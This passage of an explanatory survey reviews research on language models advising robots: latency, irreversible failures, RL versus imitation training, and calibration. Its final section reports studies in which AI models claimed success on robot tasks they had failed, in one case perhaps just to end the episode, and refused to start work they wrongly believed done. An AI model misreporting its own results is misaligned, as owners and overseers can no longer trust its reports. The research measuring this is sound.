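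SayCan used a similar division of labour in 2022, with a language model choosing among skills the robot already had. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a Unitree G1 guided by GPT-6-Astra. The system has no trained controller (VLA) between GPT-6-Astra and the robot's skills, which include walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, and GPT-6-Astra uses the recordings to build a 3D model of the room. This lets GPT-6-Astra refer during a task to places the robot's cameras can't currently see. Each skill returns a signal of success or failure, which GPT-6-Astra can use to change its next decision.

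Huh and colleagues show the robot doing two chores. In one, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person says they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to get it and to throw out a bad carton. The robot remembers which drawer holds the medicine, opens it, hands the medicine over and discards the carton.

These are impressive demonstrations for an adviser with no training in that kitchen. They show that the system can complete such errands, but two chores on video are not enough to show how often it would succeed or how often a person would have to step in. They also lack a comparison with another way of choosing the same skills, which is needed to isolate the value of the advice. Speed is also a concern, because the video of the robot taking an object from a drawer runs at 4 to 14 times normal speed.

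People may not always have to write the skills. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-Agent0, a system in which a supervising agent combines several candidate solutions into a final program. Using only low-level commands, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

Training on robot data is the main alternative. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 everyday challenges that roboticist Benjie Holson set in September 2025, such as opening a door with a round knob or buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. Holson expected them to take years. Within months, Physical Intelligence, which developed the VLA π0.5, had completed 11 of them. This suggests that trained robots can do some of the delicate work that GPT-6-Astra struggles with, but a count of completed challenges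 is not a success rate either. The two sets of results also aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

### Protective stops, hot motors and dropped toys

In simulation, GPT-6-Astra often succeeded by trying again, but on a physical robot a failed attempt can end the trial. Many robot arms have a protective stop, which halts the arm when it meets too much resistance. A gripper triggered the stop by touching the table while folding thin cloth, and a plug triggered it by hitting the edge of a socket. On one arm, two of the three plug trials ended with a collision fault in a joint, and the model could not recover from faults like these.

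A simple calculation shows how much this reduces the value of retries. Suppose each attempt succeeds 30% of the time. If failures are harmless and independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that 40% of failures end the trial. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 52%

Even unlimited attempts would not raise the success rate above 52%. High success rates from simulations that allow extra steps may therefore be poor predictors of how often a physical robot would complete the same task.

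Heat also limited the number of attempts. The jointed fingers stalled under load during repeated grasps, and GPT-6-Astra stopped when they reached 62°C because of a temperature limit it had set for itself. A wheeled robot's torso overheated in both attempts to collect flowers in a basket, and the robot placed one flower out of eight across the two attempts. The researchers regard overheating as a hardware problem, not a failure of the model. But slow advice can make it worse, because a motor that holds up an arm or a torso may have to keep working while the robot waits for the model's response.

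Some mistakes were impossible to undo. In its one failed attempt with the plush toy, the humanoid knocked or dropped the toy off the table. It could not bend down to pick it up because the researchers had locked its legs and waist for the task.

GPT-6-Astra did recover from some smaller mishaps. When a robot arm bumped the bowl it was supposed to place a container in, the model detected that the bowl had moved, raised the container and lined it up again.

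### Advice that goes out of date

The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for GPT-6-Astra to respond. A typical request took 25 seconds. The humanoid's two successful attempts to pick up the toy and drop it back on the table took about 75 and 88 minutes.

The robot could stay upright during these pauses because the model did not control its balance. For walking, GPT-6-Astra chose the direction and duration of each movement, and the manufacturer's controller moved the legs. In all three trials, the humanoid walked up to a table and stopped without touching it. The model shortened the steps as the robot got closer, and the robot stopped an estimated 15–20 cm from the table, although the instruction asked for about 10 cm.

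Long pauses do little harm when the toy and the table stay where they are. In the simulated home, time kept passing, so conditions could change before the robot acted. The home was a one-bedroom apartment with working appliances, flowing water and food that cooks and burns. GPT-6-Astra controlled a two-armed wheeled robot, saw through the robot's own cameras and was given no demonstrations.

In one episode, GPT-6-Astra watched through the head camera as the robot fried an egg, and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, but the burner was not off until about 90 seconds after the egg set, and by then the egg was charred. The robot probably spent the other 80 or so seconds moving its arm and waiting for further decisions, so a faster first decision would not have saved the egg.

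Advice like this is correct for the situation the model saw but wrong for the one in which the robot acts. How often this happens depends on the delay, D, and on how quickly the situation changes. If changes that would make the advice wrong happen at random, once every T seconds on average, then

P(advice is still right) = e^(−D/T)

If a change that would make the advice wrong happens once every ten minutes, advice that was right when the model formed it is still right after a 25-second delay 96% of the time. With one such change a minute, this falls to 66%. Over ten decisions in a row, the chance that none of the advice goes out of date is 66% at the slower rate and less than 2% at the faster one.

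The model's confidence may not reveal this problem. An adviser could state 99% confidence that the burner should be turned off now, and be right 99% of the time about the image in front of it. It would appear well calibrated in a test that grades each recommendation against that image, but overconfident in one that grades how the breakfast turns out.

An egg cooks predictably, which makes the problem easier to solve. If the robot needs 90 seconds to turn off the burner, the adviser should start more than 90 seconds before the egg is done, because a hot pan keeps cooking after the burner is off. It could also give the job to a faster program in advance, for example by setting a timer. The researchers conclude that GPT-6-Astra instead reasoned as though nothing would change before it acted.

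They also propose scoring future tests on both what a robot achieves and when it finishes. In their example, someone who has to leave in 15 minutes asks for breakfast. Egg and toast are worth 0.8, and adding coffee raises this to 1. The meal keeps its full value for the first 15 minutes, then loses value steadily until it is worth nothing at 30 minutes. If the score is the meal's initial value multiplied by the fraction that remains when it is served, egg and toast after 14 minutes score 0.8, while the full breakfast after 21 minutes scores 1 × 9/15 = 0.6. More thinking would improve the score only if the better breakfast raised it by more than the delay lowered it.

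### Hazards the robot creates itself

Several other episodes in the apartment went wrong because the robot caused a problem that it then ignored or could not fix. It opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. While moving a book to tidy a desk, it knocked other objects to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. In another episode, a sink with a closed drain overflowed onto the floor because GPT-6-Astra kept pushing an unfamiliar tap handle that it needed to turn.

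The usual way of grading simulated tasks can miss such hazards because it checks only whether certain facts are true at one moment. The refrigerator was closed by the end of the episode, so a final check would find nothing wrong. The researchers also cite a bacon-cooking task from the BEHAVIOR benchmark, which the robot can pass even if it leaves the stove on or burns the bacon.

A checker that follows the whole episode could apply rules with deadlines, such as "close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it" or "turn off an empty burner within two minutes". The researchers suggest such rules for future tests but have not yet run a full test with them. They describe five representative failures from the apartment, which show how advice can go wrong there but not how often.

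*IS-Bench* (2025) tested more systematically whether models notice and reduce risks that arise during household tasks. It used a simulator in which only the robot's actions changed anything, and it graded the process as well as the result. Even the best models at the time did not consistently recognise the risks or deal with them. The main difficulty seemed to be noticing a risk. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. The results are more than a year old, so current models may do better. But the safety checks had no deadlines, so they could not penalise a robot that dealt with a hazard too late.

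If noticing is the main difficulty, a simple program might help more than further reasoning. It could record every door the robot opens and every burner or tap it turns on, and remind the adviser when one has been left open or on for too long. It would have flagged the refrigerator after a minute, but it would not have stopped the sink from overflowing, because the robot did not know how to turn off the tap.

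## Studies that compare trained and untrained advisers

Testing a language model on the same task before and after training is a direct way to measure what the training adds. Researchers mainly use imitation or reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation, the model learns to reproduce actions chosen by a person, a program or a stronger model, as BERT did with its oracle. RL takes place in the task's own environment. Sometimes notes in the model's input are enough without either kind of training, as they were for GPT-6-Astra on SIMPLE.

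### Learning a grid world by trial and error

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind. Its method, GLAM, was used to train Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters, in a version of BabyAI that describes the grid in words. The agent had six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle (which opens a door).

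GLAM does not wait for the model to write a command. It calculates how likely the model would be to write each permitted one, by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

P(command) = P(first word, given the prompt) × P(second word, given the prompt and the first word)

Suppose only three commands are available. If the model gives "go" a probability of 0.5 and then "forward" a probability of 0.8, "go forward" scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If "turn left" scores 0.15 and "turn right" 0.12, the total is 0.67. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of 60%, 22% and 18%, which the agent uses to pick a command at random. This method can never give the agent a command that doesn't exist, as the household plans from 2022 often did. The drawback is that the model has to score every command at every step.

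The update uses PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The model also learns to predict how much reward it will get from each situation. If it predicted 0.4, PPO raises the probability of the commands it gave when the agent reaches the goal for a reward of 1, and lowers it when the agent fails. PPO also limits how much each update changes the policy, so a single lucky episode has little effect.

Carta and colleagues trained Flan-T5 on a mixture of tasks, such as fetching an object or unlocking a door, in a room with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Its general knowledge of language made learning much faster, since a similar network not pretrained on text was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps.

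The researchers then changed the task without further training. Success did not change when they replaced the objects with ones that had not appeared in training, such as a tree, and it fell by only 13% when they used invented names such as "faze dax". The model had apparently learned how to use descriptions of where things are, regardless of their names.

Other changes reduced success much more. When the commands were replaced with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the trained model's success fell by 87%, to 12%, while the untrained model succeeded 1% of the time. On a new combination of familiar tasks, picking up one object and then another, the trained model succeeded 12% of the time, the untrained one 7% and random actions 5%. When the commands were in French, the trained model succeeded only 2% of the time even on the simple task of walking to an object, compared with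 30% for random actions. An agent that acts at random eventually reaches the right place, while a trained one can keep repeating the same wrong action.

Carta and colleagues also compared RL with imitation on the walking task. After 400,000 steps of RL, Flan-T5 succeeded 82% of the time. When it was instead trained to imitate 400,000 steps taken by a program that never failed, it succeeded 73% of the time. With invented object names, the success rates were 74% and 63%. The imitation results have margins of error of seven or eight points, so the advantage of RL may be smaller than it looks.

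### Buttons with unknown rewards

A grid world tests several abilities at once. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, to examine why language models choose badly. In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know.

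Suppose an agent can choose among five buttons. Green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. Red looks best, but that result may have been luck, and yellow could be better. The agent has to balance using what it has learned against learning more.

A standard rule for this, upper confidence bound (UCB), tries every button once and then adds a bonus for uncertainty. One version is

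score = average reward so far + √(1 / number of presses)

UCB would press yellow next. If yellow paid 0, its score would be 0 + 1 = 1. Red would have 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and green 0.27 + 0.71 = 0.98, so UCB would then press red. As red's bonus shrank, UCB would try the other buttons again unless red kept paying well.

Schmied and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B) in games of 50 presses each and found three problems.

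The most widespread failure was greediness, settling too early on the best option seen so far. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried four on average and the two larger models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. If the larger models had picked their 6.5 buttons at random, they would never have tried the best one in 35% of games.

The second was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the input. The researchers took a record of earlier button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2B model then chose the most frequent button as much as 96% of the time, even though another button had given a higher reward. For the 27B model, the figure was 14%. An adviser with this bias could keep recommending a movement because the robot has already tried it many times, much as Gumaan's small models repeated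 failed tool calls.

### Correct reasoning, wrong action

The third problem is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB calculation before each press and then act on it. The model worked out the right button 87% of the time. Even then, it made the optimal choice only 21% of the time and the greedy choice, the best button already tried, 58% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper gives 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy presses, but the pattern is the same.

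Under these definitions, the best button already tried can differ from the UCB choice only while some buttons remain untried, which means that every press counted as greedy was a failure to try a new button. A model that stops exploring after ten presses can repeat that failure 40 times, so the 58% may reflect one persistent tendency rather than many separate mistakes.

Schmied and colleagues then used RL to train the 2B and 9B models on their own written reasoning. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the record contained up to ten repetitions, the share of its choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it still strongly favored that button when the record contained many more.

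The paper also concludes that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model but report training results for the two smaller ones. Better choices after training could come from better reasoning, closer agreement between reasoning and action, or both.

Some simpler changes helped more. Making the agent try every button once gave the largest improvement. After seeing the result of each button, the 27B model chose nearly as well as UCB without any training. Trying every button is easy, but a robot can't safely try every action. A bonus for trying new buttons during RL also worked, raising the share the 2B model tried from 50% to 70%.

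Imitation did better here than it had in GLAM. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the 2B model performed about as well as UCB. One likely reason is that UCB is a short rule that works in any state of the game, so the demonstrations leave out little. But as with BERT's oracle, anyone who has UCB could use it directly instead of training a model to imitate it.

The researchers also used a film-recommendation task to compare training a model with giving it information in the prompt. Each prompt described a user's tastes and listed the results of earlier choices. With this information but no RL training, the models did little better than choosing at random. After RL, the 2B model roughly matched a UCB-type algorithm.

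RL also helped in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the board. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the 2B model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. It reached only 0.45 without a list of legal moves in the prompt, so part of its skill depended on another program ruling out impossible moves.

### The gap in newer models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models may not have the same problem. *PaperGuide* (2026) reran the UCB test with three buttons on Qwen2.5-7B and on a model of the same size trained to read research papers. When the reasoning was correct, Qwen's action matched it 41.6% of the time and the trained model's action matched it 50.3% of the time. Random presses would match a third of the time. But the reasoning was correct in only 13.7% and 16.5% of steps, respectively, so the main problem for both models was working out the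 answer.

The evidence on larger models comes from other tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined whether models call an external tool when they have judged that they need one. It subtracted the share of cases with a wrong judgement and a correct action from the share with a correct judgement and a wrong action. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the version that reasons at length. The two kinds of mismatch could cancel out, so the second figure doesn't prove that judgement and action nearly always agreed. Still, it suggests that general training in reasoning can remove much of the gap between judgement and action without training on the specific task.

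Recent models still show the gap. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four of them managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the model wrote a diagnosis of the situation, such as a port delay or a failing supplier, and placed an order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week.

Their results nevertheless differed widely. Deb and Krishnan set 0 as the score of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 as the score of a program that makes statistical inferences from the same observations as the models. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two scored below zero. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, but their records suggest that they spent too much on protection, for instance by flying in goods at $15 a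 unit when a missed sale cost $20. An adviser can therefore diagnose a problem correctly and still do too little or too much about it. The program had an advantage over the models because it worked from the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while they had only a description in words.

A model may choose a wrong action for reasons other than failing to follow its written reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers moved part of the reasoning from one decision in a grid world to another and made the model act at once, and its action followed the transplanted reasoning. The study also found that some failures arose even though the model had the information it needed. A check that only tests whether an adviser has understood the situation would miss these failures.

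### Imitating a stronger model

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs an environment in which the model can fail many times, while imitation needs only a record of another agent's actions. In 2026 that agent is often another language model. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) transferred skills for long tasks from stronger models to weaker ones. Their main test was AppWorld, where an agent uses everyday apps on a person's behalf. The table gives success rates on 168 tasks that were not in the training data.

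| Model | Before training | After imitating Qwen3.6-27B | After imitating GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 29.8% | 59.1% |
| The stronger model itself | | 60.7% | 89.3% |

Every model had a worked example in its prompt, including before training. For these two students, one example was clearly no substitute for imitation.

The student model learned from a stronger model's actions and a one- or two-sentence summary of each decision. The training data left out the stronger model's full reasoning, which companies such as OpenAI keep hidden. With Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B scored 17.9% when trained on actions alone, 34.5% on actions with summaries, and 29.2% on actions with the full reasoning. When tested, the student reasoned in its own way before acting. This suggests that a model can learn what to do on long tasks without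 copying how another model thinks, although the difference between summaries and full reasoning on AppWorld was not statistically significant.

Imitation can also erase older skills, so Kopiczko and colleagues mixed in the student's own earlier answers to general questions, which made up 15% of the training samples. Qwen3-4B's score on a mathematics test fell only from 74.7% to 73.3%. When the mixed-in answers came instead from the student's own attempts at AppWorld, success after training was only 8.3%, because the training also preserved the behaviour it was supposed to change.

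Another weakness of good demonstrations is that they rarely show how to recover from a mistake. Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, tested this using a teacher that was a copy of the student with written guidance in its input. In one version, the student learned from the teacher's own attempts. In another, the student acted first, and the teacher then showed what to do from the situation the student had reached. These situations contained an uncorrected mistake in 83–85% of cases, compared with 14–19% in the teacher's attempts.

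Both versions worked well. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 37% to 70% after training on the teacher's attempts and to 72% after training on the student's. In WebShop, where the agent searches an online shop for a product, it rose from 7% to 70% and 73%, respectively. Starting from the student's situations worked best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though often by only a few points. The difference was clearer when the researchers restarted Qwen3-14B in the middle of a failed attempt, where the model trained on the student's situations recovered best. This may help explain why imitating a perfect program worked less well in GLAM.

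The teacher has to be free to choose the whole action. When the student also wrote the action and the teacher only corrected it word by word, Qwen3-8B reached 61% in ALFWorld and 59% in WebShop. If the student began an action badly, the teacher had few sensible ways to finish it.

### When the task changes

GLAM's results with synonyms and French raised the question of how well training carries over to new tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train each Qwen2.5 model in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. The table shows scores for the 7B model. The last column averages the scores of the four versions trained in other environments.

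| Environment | Before training | Trained here | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | 32.5 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | 31.1 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | 37.8 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | 25.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Training added 15 to 65 points when advisers were tested in the environment they were trained in, but an average of only 3.4 points in other environments. Most of that gain came from BabyAI, and the average across the other four environments was less than two points.

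Transfer was much better within an environment than between environments. Training on the easier WebShop tasks alone raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. New tasks are therefore a smaller problem than new rules, commands or kinds of feedback.

Training in one environment could lower the score in another. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. Training on SearchQA, which requires skills similar to WebShop's, raised the WebShop score to 47.1 because the agent had learned to write better searches. The trained agents also tended to stick to an early conclusion without checking it, which accounted for more than 10% of failures in every environment.

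Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, report a less favourable pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. As RL continued, scores rose in the training environment and fell in the others. One possible reason for the difference is that they gave the model some skill in all four environments before RL, so it had more skill to lose.

Liu and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage. Having the model write out its reasoning during RL helped it keep its skills in other environments, even when this did not raise its score in the training environment. Adding irrelevant details to the descriptions also helped, probably because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered. Imitation training before RL protected skills in the environments it covered but weakened performance in those it left out. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, carried over to a simulated science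 laboratory better than training on household chores did, so realistic training tasks were not necessarily better.

Skills in written planning may transfer more easily. Zhao and colleagues used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 PlanningBench problems and tested it on two sets of travel-planning problems. The share of fully correct plans rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner and from 50.9% to 58.4% on ChinaTravel. Training on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch gave only 33.9% and 52.4%.

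The quality of the reward seems to explain part of this. Training on an earlier batch of about 1,000 problems produced no clear gain and made the model worse at following general instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model earned reward for plans that were only partly right, because too many of those problems had several acceptable answers. Later problems usually had one best solution. The travel tests also involve making plans that meet a list of requirements, as PlanningBench does, so moving to them is a much smaller change than moving from a grid world to an online shop.

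### Trained specialists and newer general models

There is a strong case for training an adviser when the task is fixed. On ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 3B model scored 91.8 after training, while the untrained 7B model scored 26.6. On AppWorld, the trained Qwen3-4B did four times as well as the untrained Qwen3-32B. A small trained adviser is also cheaper and faster to run than a large untrained one.

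A newer general model can erase this advantage. Qwen3-32B's best score on AppWorld was 59.1%, reached after it was trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and slightly smaller model, scored 60.7% without any training by the researchers. On RoboDojo, GPT-6-Astra did better than the fine-tuned VLA even without notes.

These comparisons can't show how much training alone helps, because the models also differ in age, size, training data and time spent reasoning. The term "untrained" is also loose, because developers now train general models on many tasks that involve apps, tools and code. Qwen3.6-27B may have already been trained on tasks similar to AppWorld's before the researchers tested it.

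A model's size alone is a poor guide to its ability. On PlanningBench, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters produced fully correct plans for 12.2% of the problems, while one with 32 billion did so for 0.3%. In the bandit study, doubling the reasoning length allowed during RL brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. Comparing the two sizes only at the same reasoning limit would have shown the larger model's advantage, but not that the smaller one could match it with longer reasoning.

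A better design trains models of different sizes and tests each one before and after, as Xi and colleagues did with a 3B and a 7B model. In ALFWorld, the 7B model led by 13 points before training and by 0.2 points afterwards. In TextCraft, its lead shrank from 19 points to 7. Training mattered far more than size in these environments, but both models are tiny compared with GPT-6-Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results can't show how much a frontier model would gain from the same training, or whether it would lose as much as the small models did when the commands or rules changed.

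## Measurements of whether models know when they are wrong

Even well-trained advisers make mistakes, and many studies have now measured how well language models can tell when they are wrong.

### Three different judgements

An adviser on the milk errand can judge itself at three points:

- Before an action, it can state its confidence in that action, such as 95% that the robot should open the fridge now.
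- Before the errand starts, it can forecast the result, such as a 60% chance that the milk will reach the table.
- At the end, it can report whether the milk is on the table.

An adviser can be well calibrated on one of these judgements but not on another. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time at each step and always states 95% confidence in that step, which is perfect calibration. If any error ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time, so an adviser that also forecast a 95% chance of completing the task would be overconfident by 59 points. A good forecast requires other knowledge, such as how many steps the task will take and which mistakes the robot can undo.

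Reporting whether an attempt succeeded depends on inspecting the result. An adviser could correctly forecast a 36% success rate and still report success after every attempt, so 64% of its reports would be false.

The dropout experiments with BERT measured only confidence in the next action. *VLAConf* (2026), a method for robot controllers, also distinguishes a confidence estimate made before the first movement from one that the system updates as the robot works.

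### Forecasts of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

A second experiment put a price on bad forecasts. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, and could accept or decline each one. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, so an offer with a chance p of success was worth

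p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

dollars, and accepting made sense only if p was above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A perfect forecaster would accept that half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while a model that accepted everything would earn nothing.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and earned more. It did not get better at ranking the tasks, so the extra profit came from being more selective.

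The third experiment used longer tasks, 499 bug fixes in real software, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first call for only four of the ten models, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the bug. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length did no better than the others.

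Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a similar problem on 100 harder programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Before the work, the copy could read the code but not run it. During the work it saw the record so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. The table gives the average estimates.

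| When the model estimated | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

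The estimates fell during the work about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so the decline does not seem to reflect growing awareness of trouble. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was only ten points from the actual success rate, but its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.52, barely better than chance, so stopping the attempts with the lowest confidence would have saved little.

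Seeing the finished work did not help either. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, though with 100 tasks none of these differences is reliable on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the models more confident. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix needed the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing the finished change, which failed.

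Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was nearly the same for good and bad solutions, so the instruction did not make it better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions than for good ones, but this could be due to chance. Adjusting GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates to match past results worked far better than the instruction, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30.

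Before work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Asking several models is therefore not a safe way to catch wrong predictions.

These results come mostly from coding, where automatic tests define success and an agent can usually undo a bad edit. A robot may be unable to undo a spill, and its errors may be harder to diagnose. The size of the gaps may therefore be quite different for robots. Few studies have asked models that advise robots for numerical forecasts.

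A more recent study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), used much harder problems. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Of these, 87 remained after unclear or already solved problems were removed. The model gave them an average 62% chance of being settled, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled only nine (10%).

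Part of that gap comes from the way the list was made, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates tends to pick those it has overestimated. The model's forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

### Reports of success

An adviser can still misjudge an attempt after it is over, when it no longer has to predict the result. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated home. Language models with no training on the tasks controlled a robot through commands such as "move to", "grab" and "place". The system described nearby objects in words and attached an object to the robot's arm once it was close enough, so the models did not have to interpret images or control the grip.

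The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube in a cupboard. If that worked, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. The model then reported success or failure, and the researchers checked the report against the simulator.

| Model | Attempts at the swap | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% |
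| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16 | 100% |

Every model that failed reported success after at least some of its failures. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, so about a quarter of its reports on the swap were false. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, which means its results do not show whether it would have recognised a failure. It made only 16 attempts, so its true success rate could be as low as 83%.

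Sometimes a model wrongly concluded that it had already done the task and refused to start. Shaji and colleagues counted this as a failure if the model still refused after ten requests.

False reports can also affect later attempts. The system saved each report, labelled with the model's own verdict, in a memory that the model could search on later attempts. If a quarter of DeepSeek's stored "successes" were really failures, and the errors were independent, a set of three such reports would include at least one failure about 58% of the time. The model might then copy a plan that had not worked.

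With a memory of up to three stored attempts, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did slightly better, while Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse on the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false labels caused Qwen's decline. Repeating the experiment with labels from the simulator would test this.

Recognising success is harder when the model has to rely on a camera. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models only the images from a simulated robot's viewpoint, with no signal that an action had worked. The models were supposed to end each of the 1,000 episodes by reporting the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in 58% of episodes and made a false report in 25%. GPT-5.4 reached it in 29% and made a false report in 54%, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached it in 25% and made a false report in 70%.

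In the ten models Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the robot had made no progress. The model may have misread the scene, or it may have reported success just to end the episode. The opposite mistake was also common. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and kept going until it ran out of steps.

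Telling the models when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked helped some of them. Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 14 percentage points, and its rate of false reports fell by 9 points. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in about half of its episodes.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as building a house of blocks from a picture or inserting a graphics card. Reaching the goal did not end the episode, so the model had to decide when the task was finished.

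| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended with a claim of completion | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended with a claim of completion | 82.1% | 70.9% |

An owner can use the share of success claims that are false to judge how far to trust a model's report that the job is done. The share of failures claimed as successes measures how poorly the model detects its own failures. These shares can differ greatly. If a model succeeded 95% of the time and always claimed success, only 5% of its claims would be false, but it would report all of its failures as successes.

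GPT-6-Astra made this kind of mistake with the mugs in RoboDojo, where it treated an overlap in one camera image as success. In RUIBench, the models often had the evidence they needed to recognise failure. When Bai and colleagues gave the final images to a model in a fresh session, it identified 70% of Claude's false claims and 81% of GPT-6-Astra's. The models had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. Checking the final images in a fresh session therefore seems an easy precaution, provided that the checking model also accepts real successes. Otherwise the robot would keep redoing finished work.

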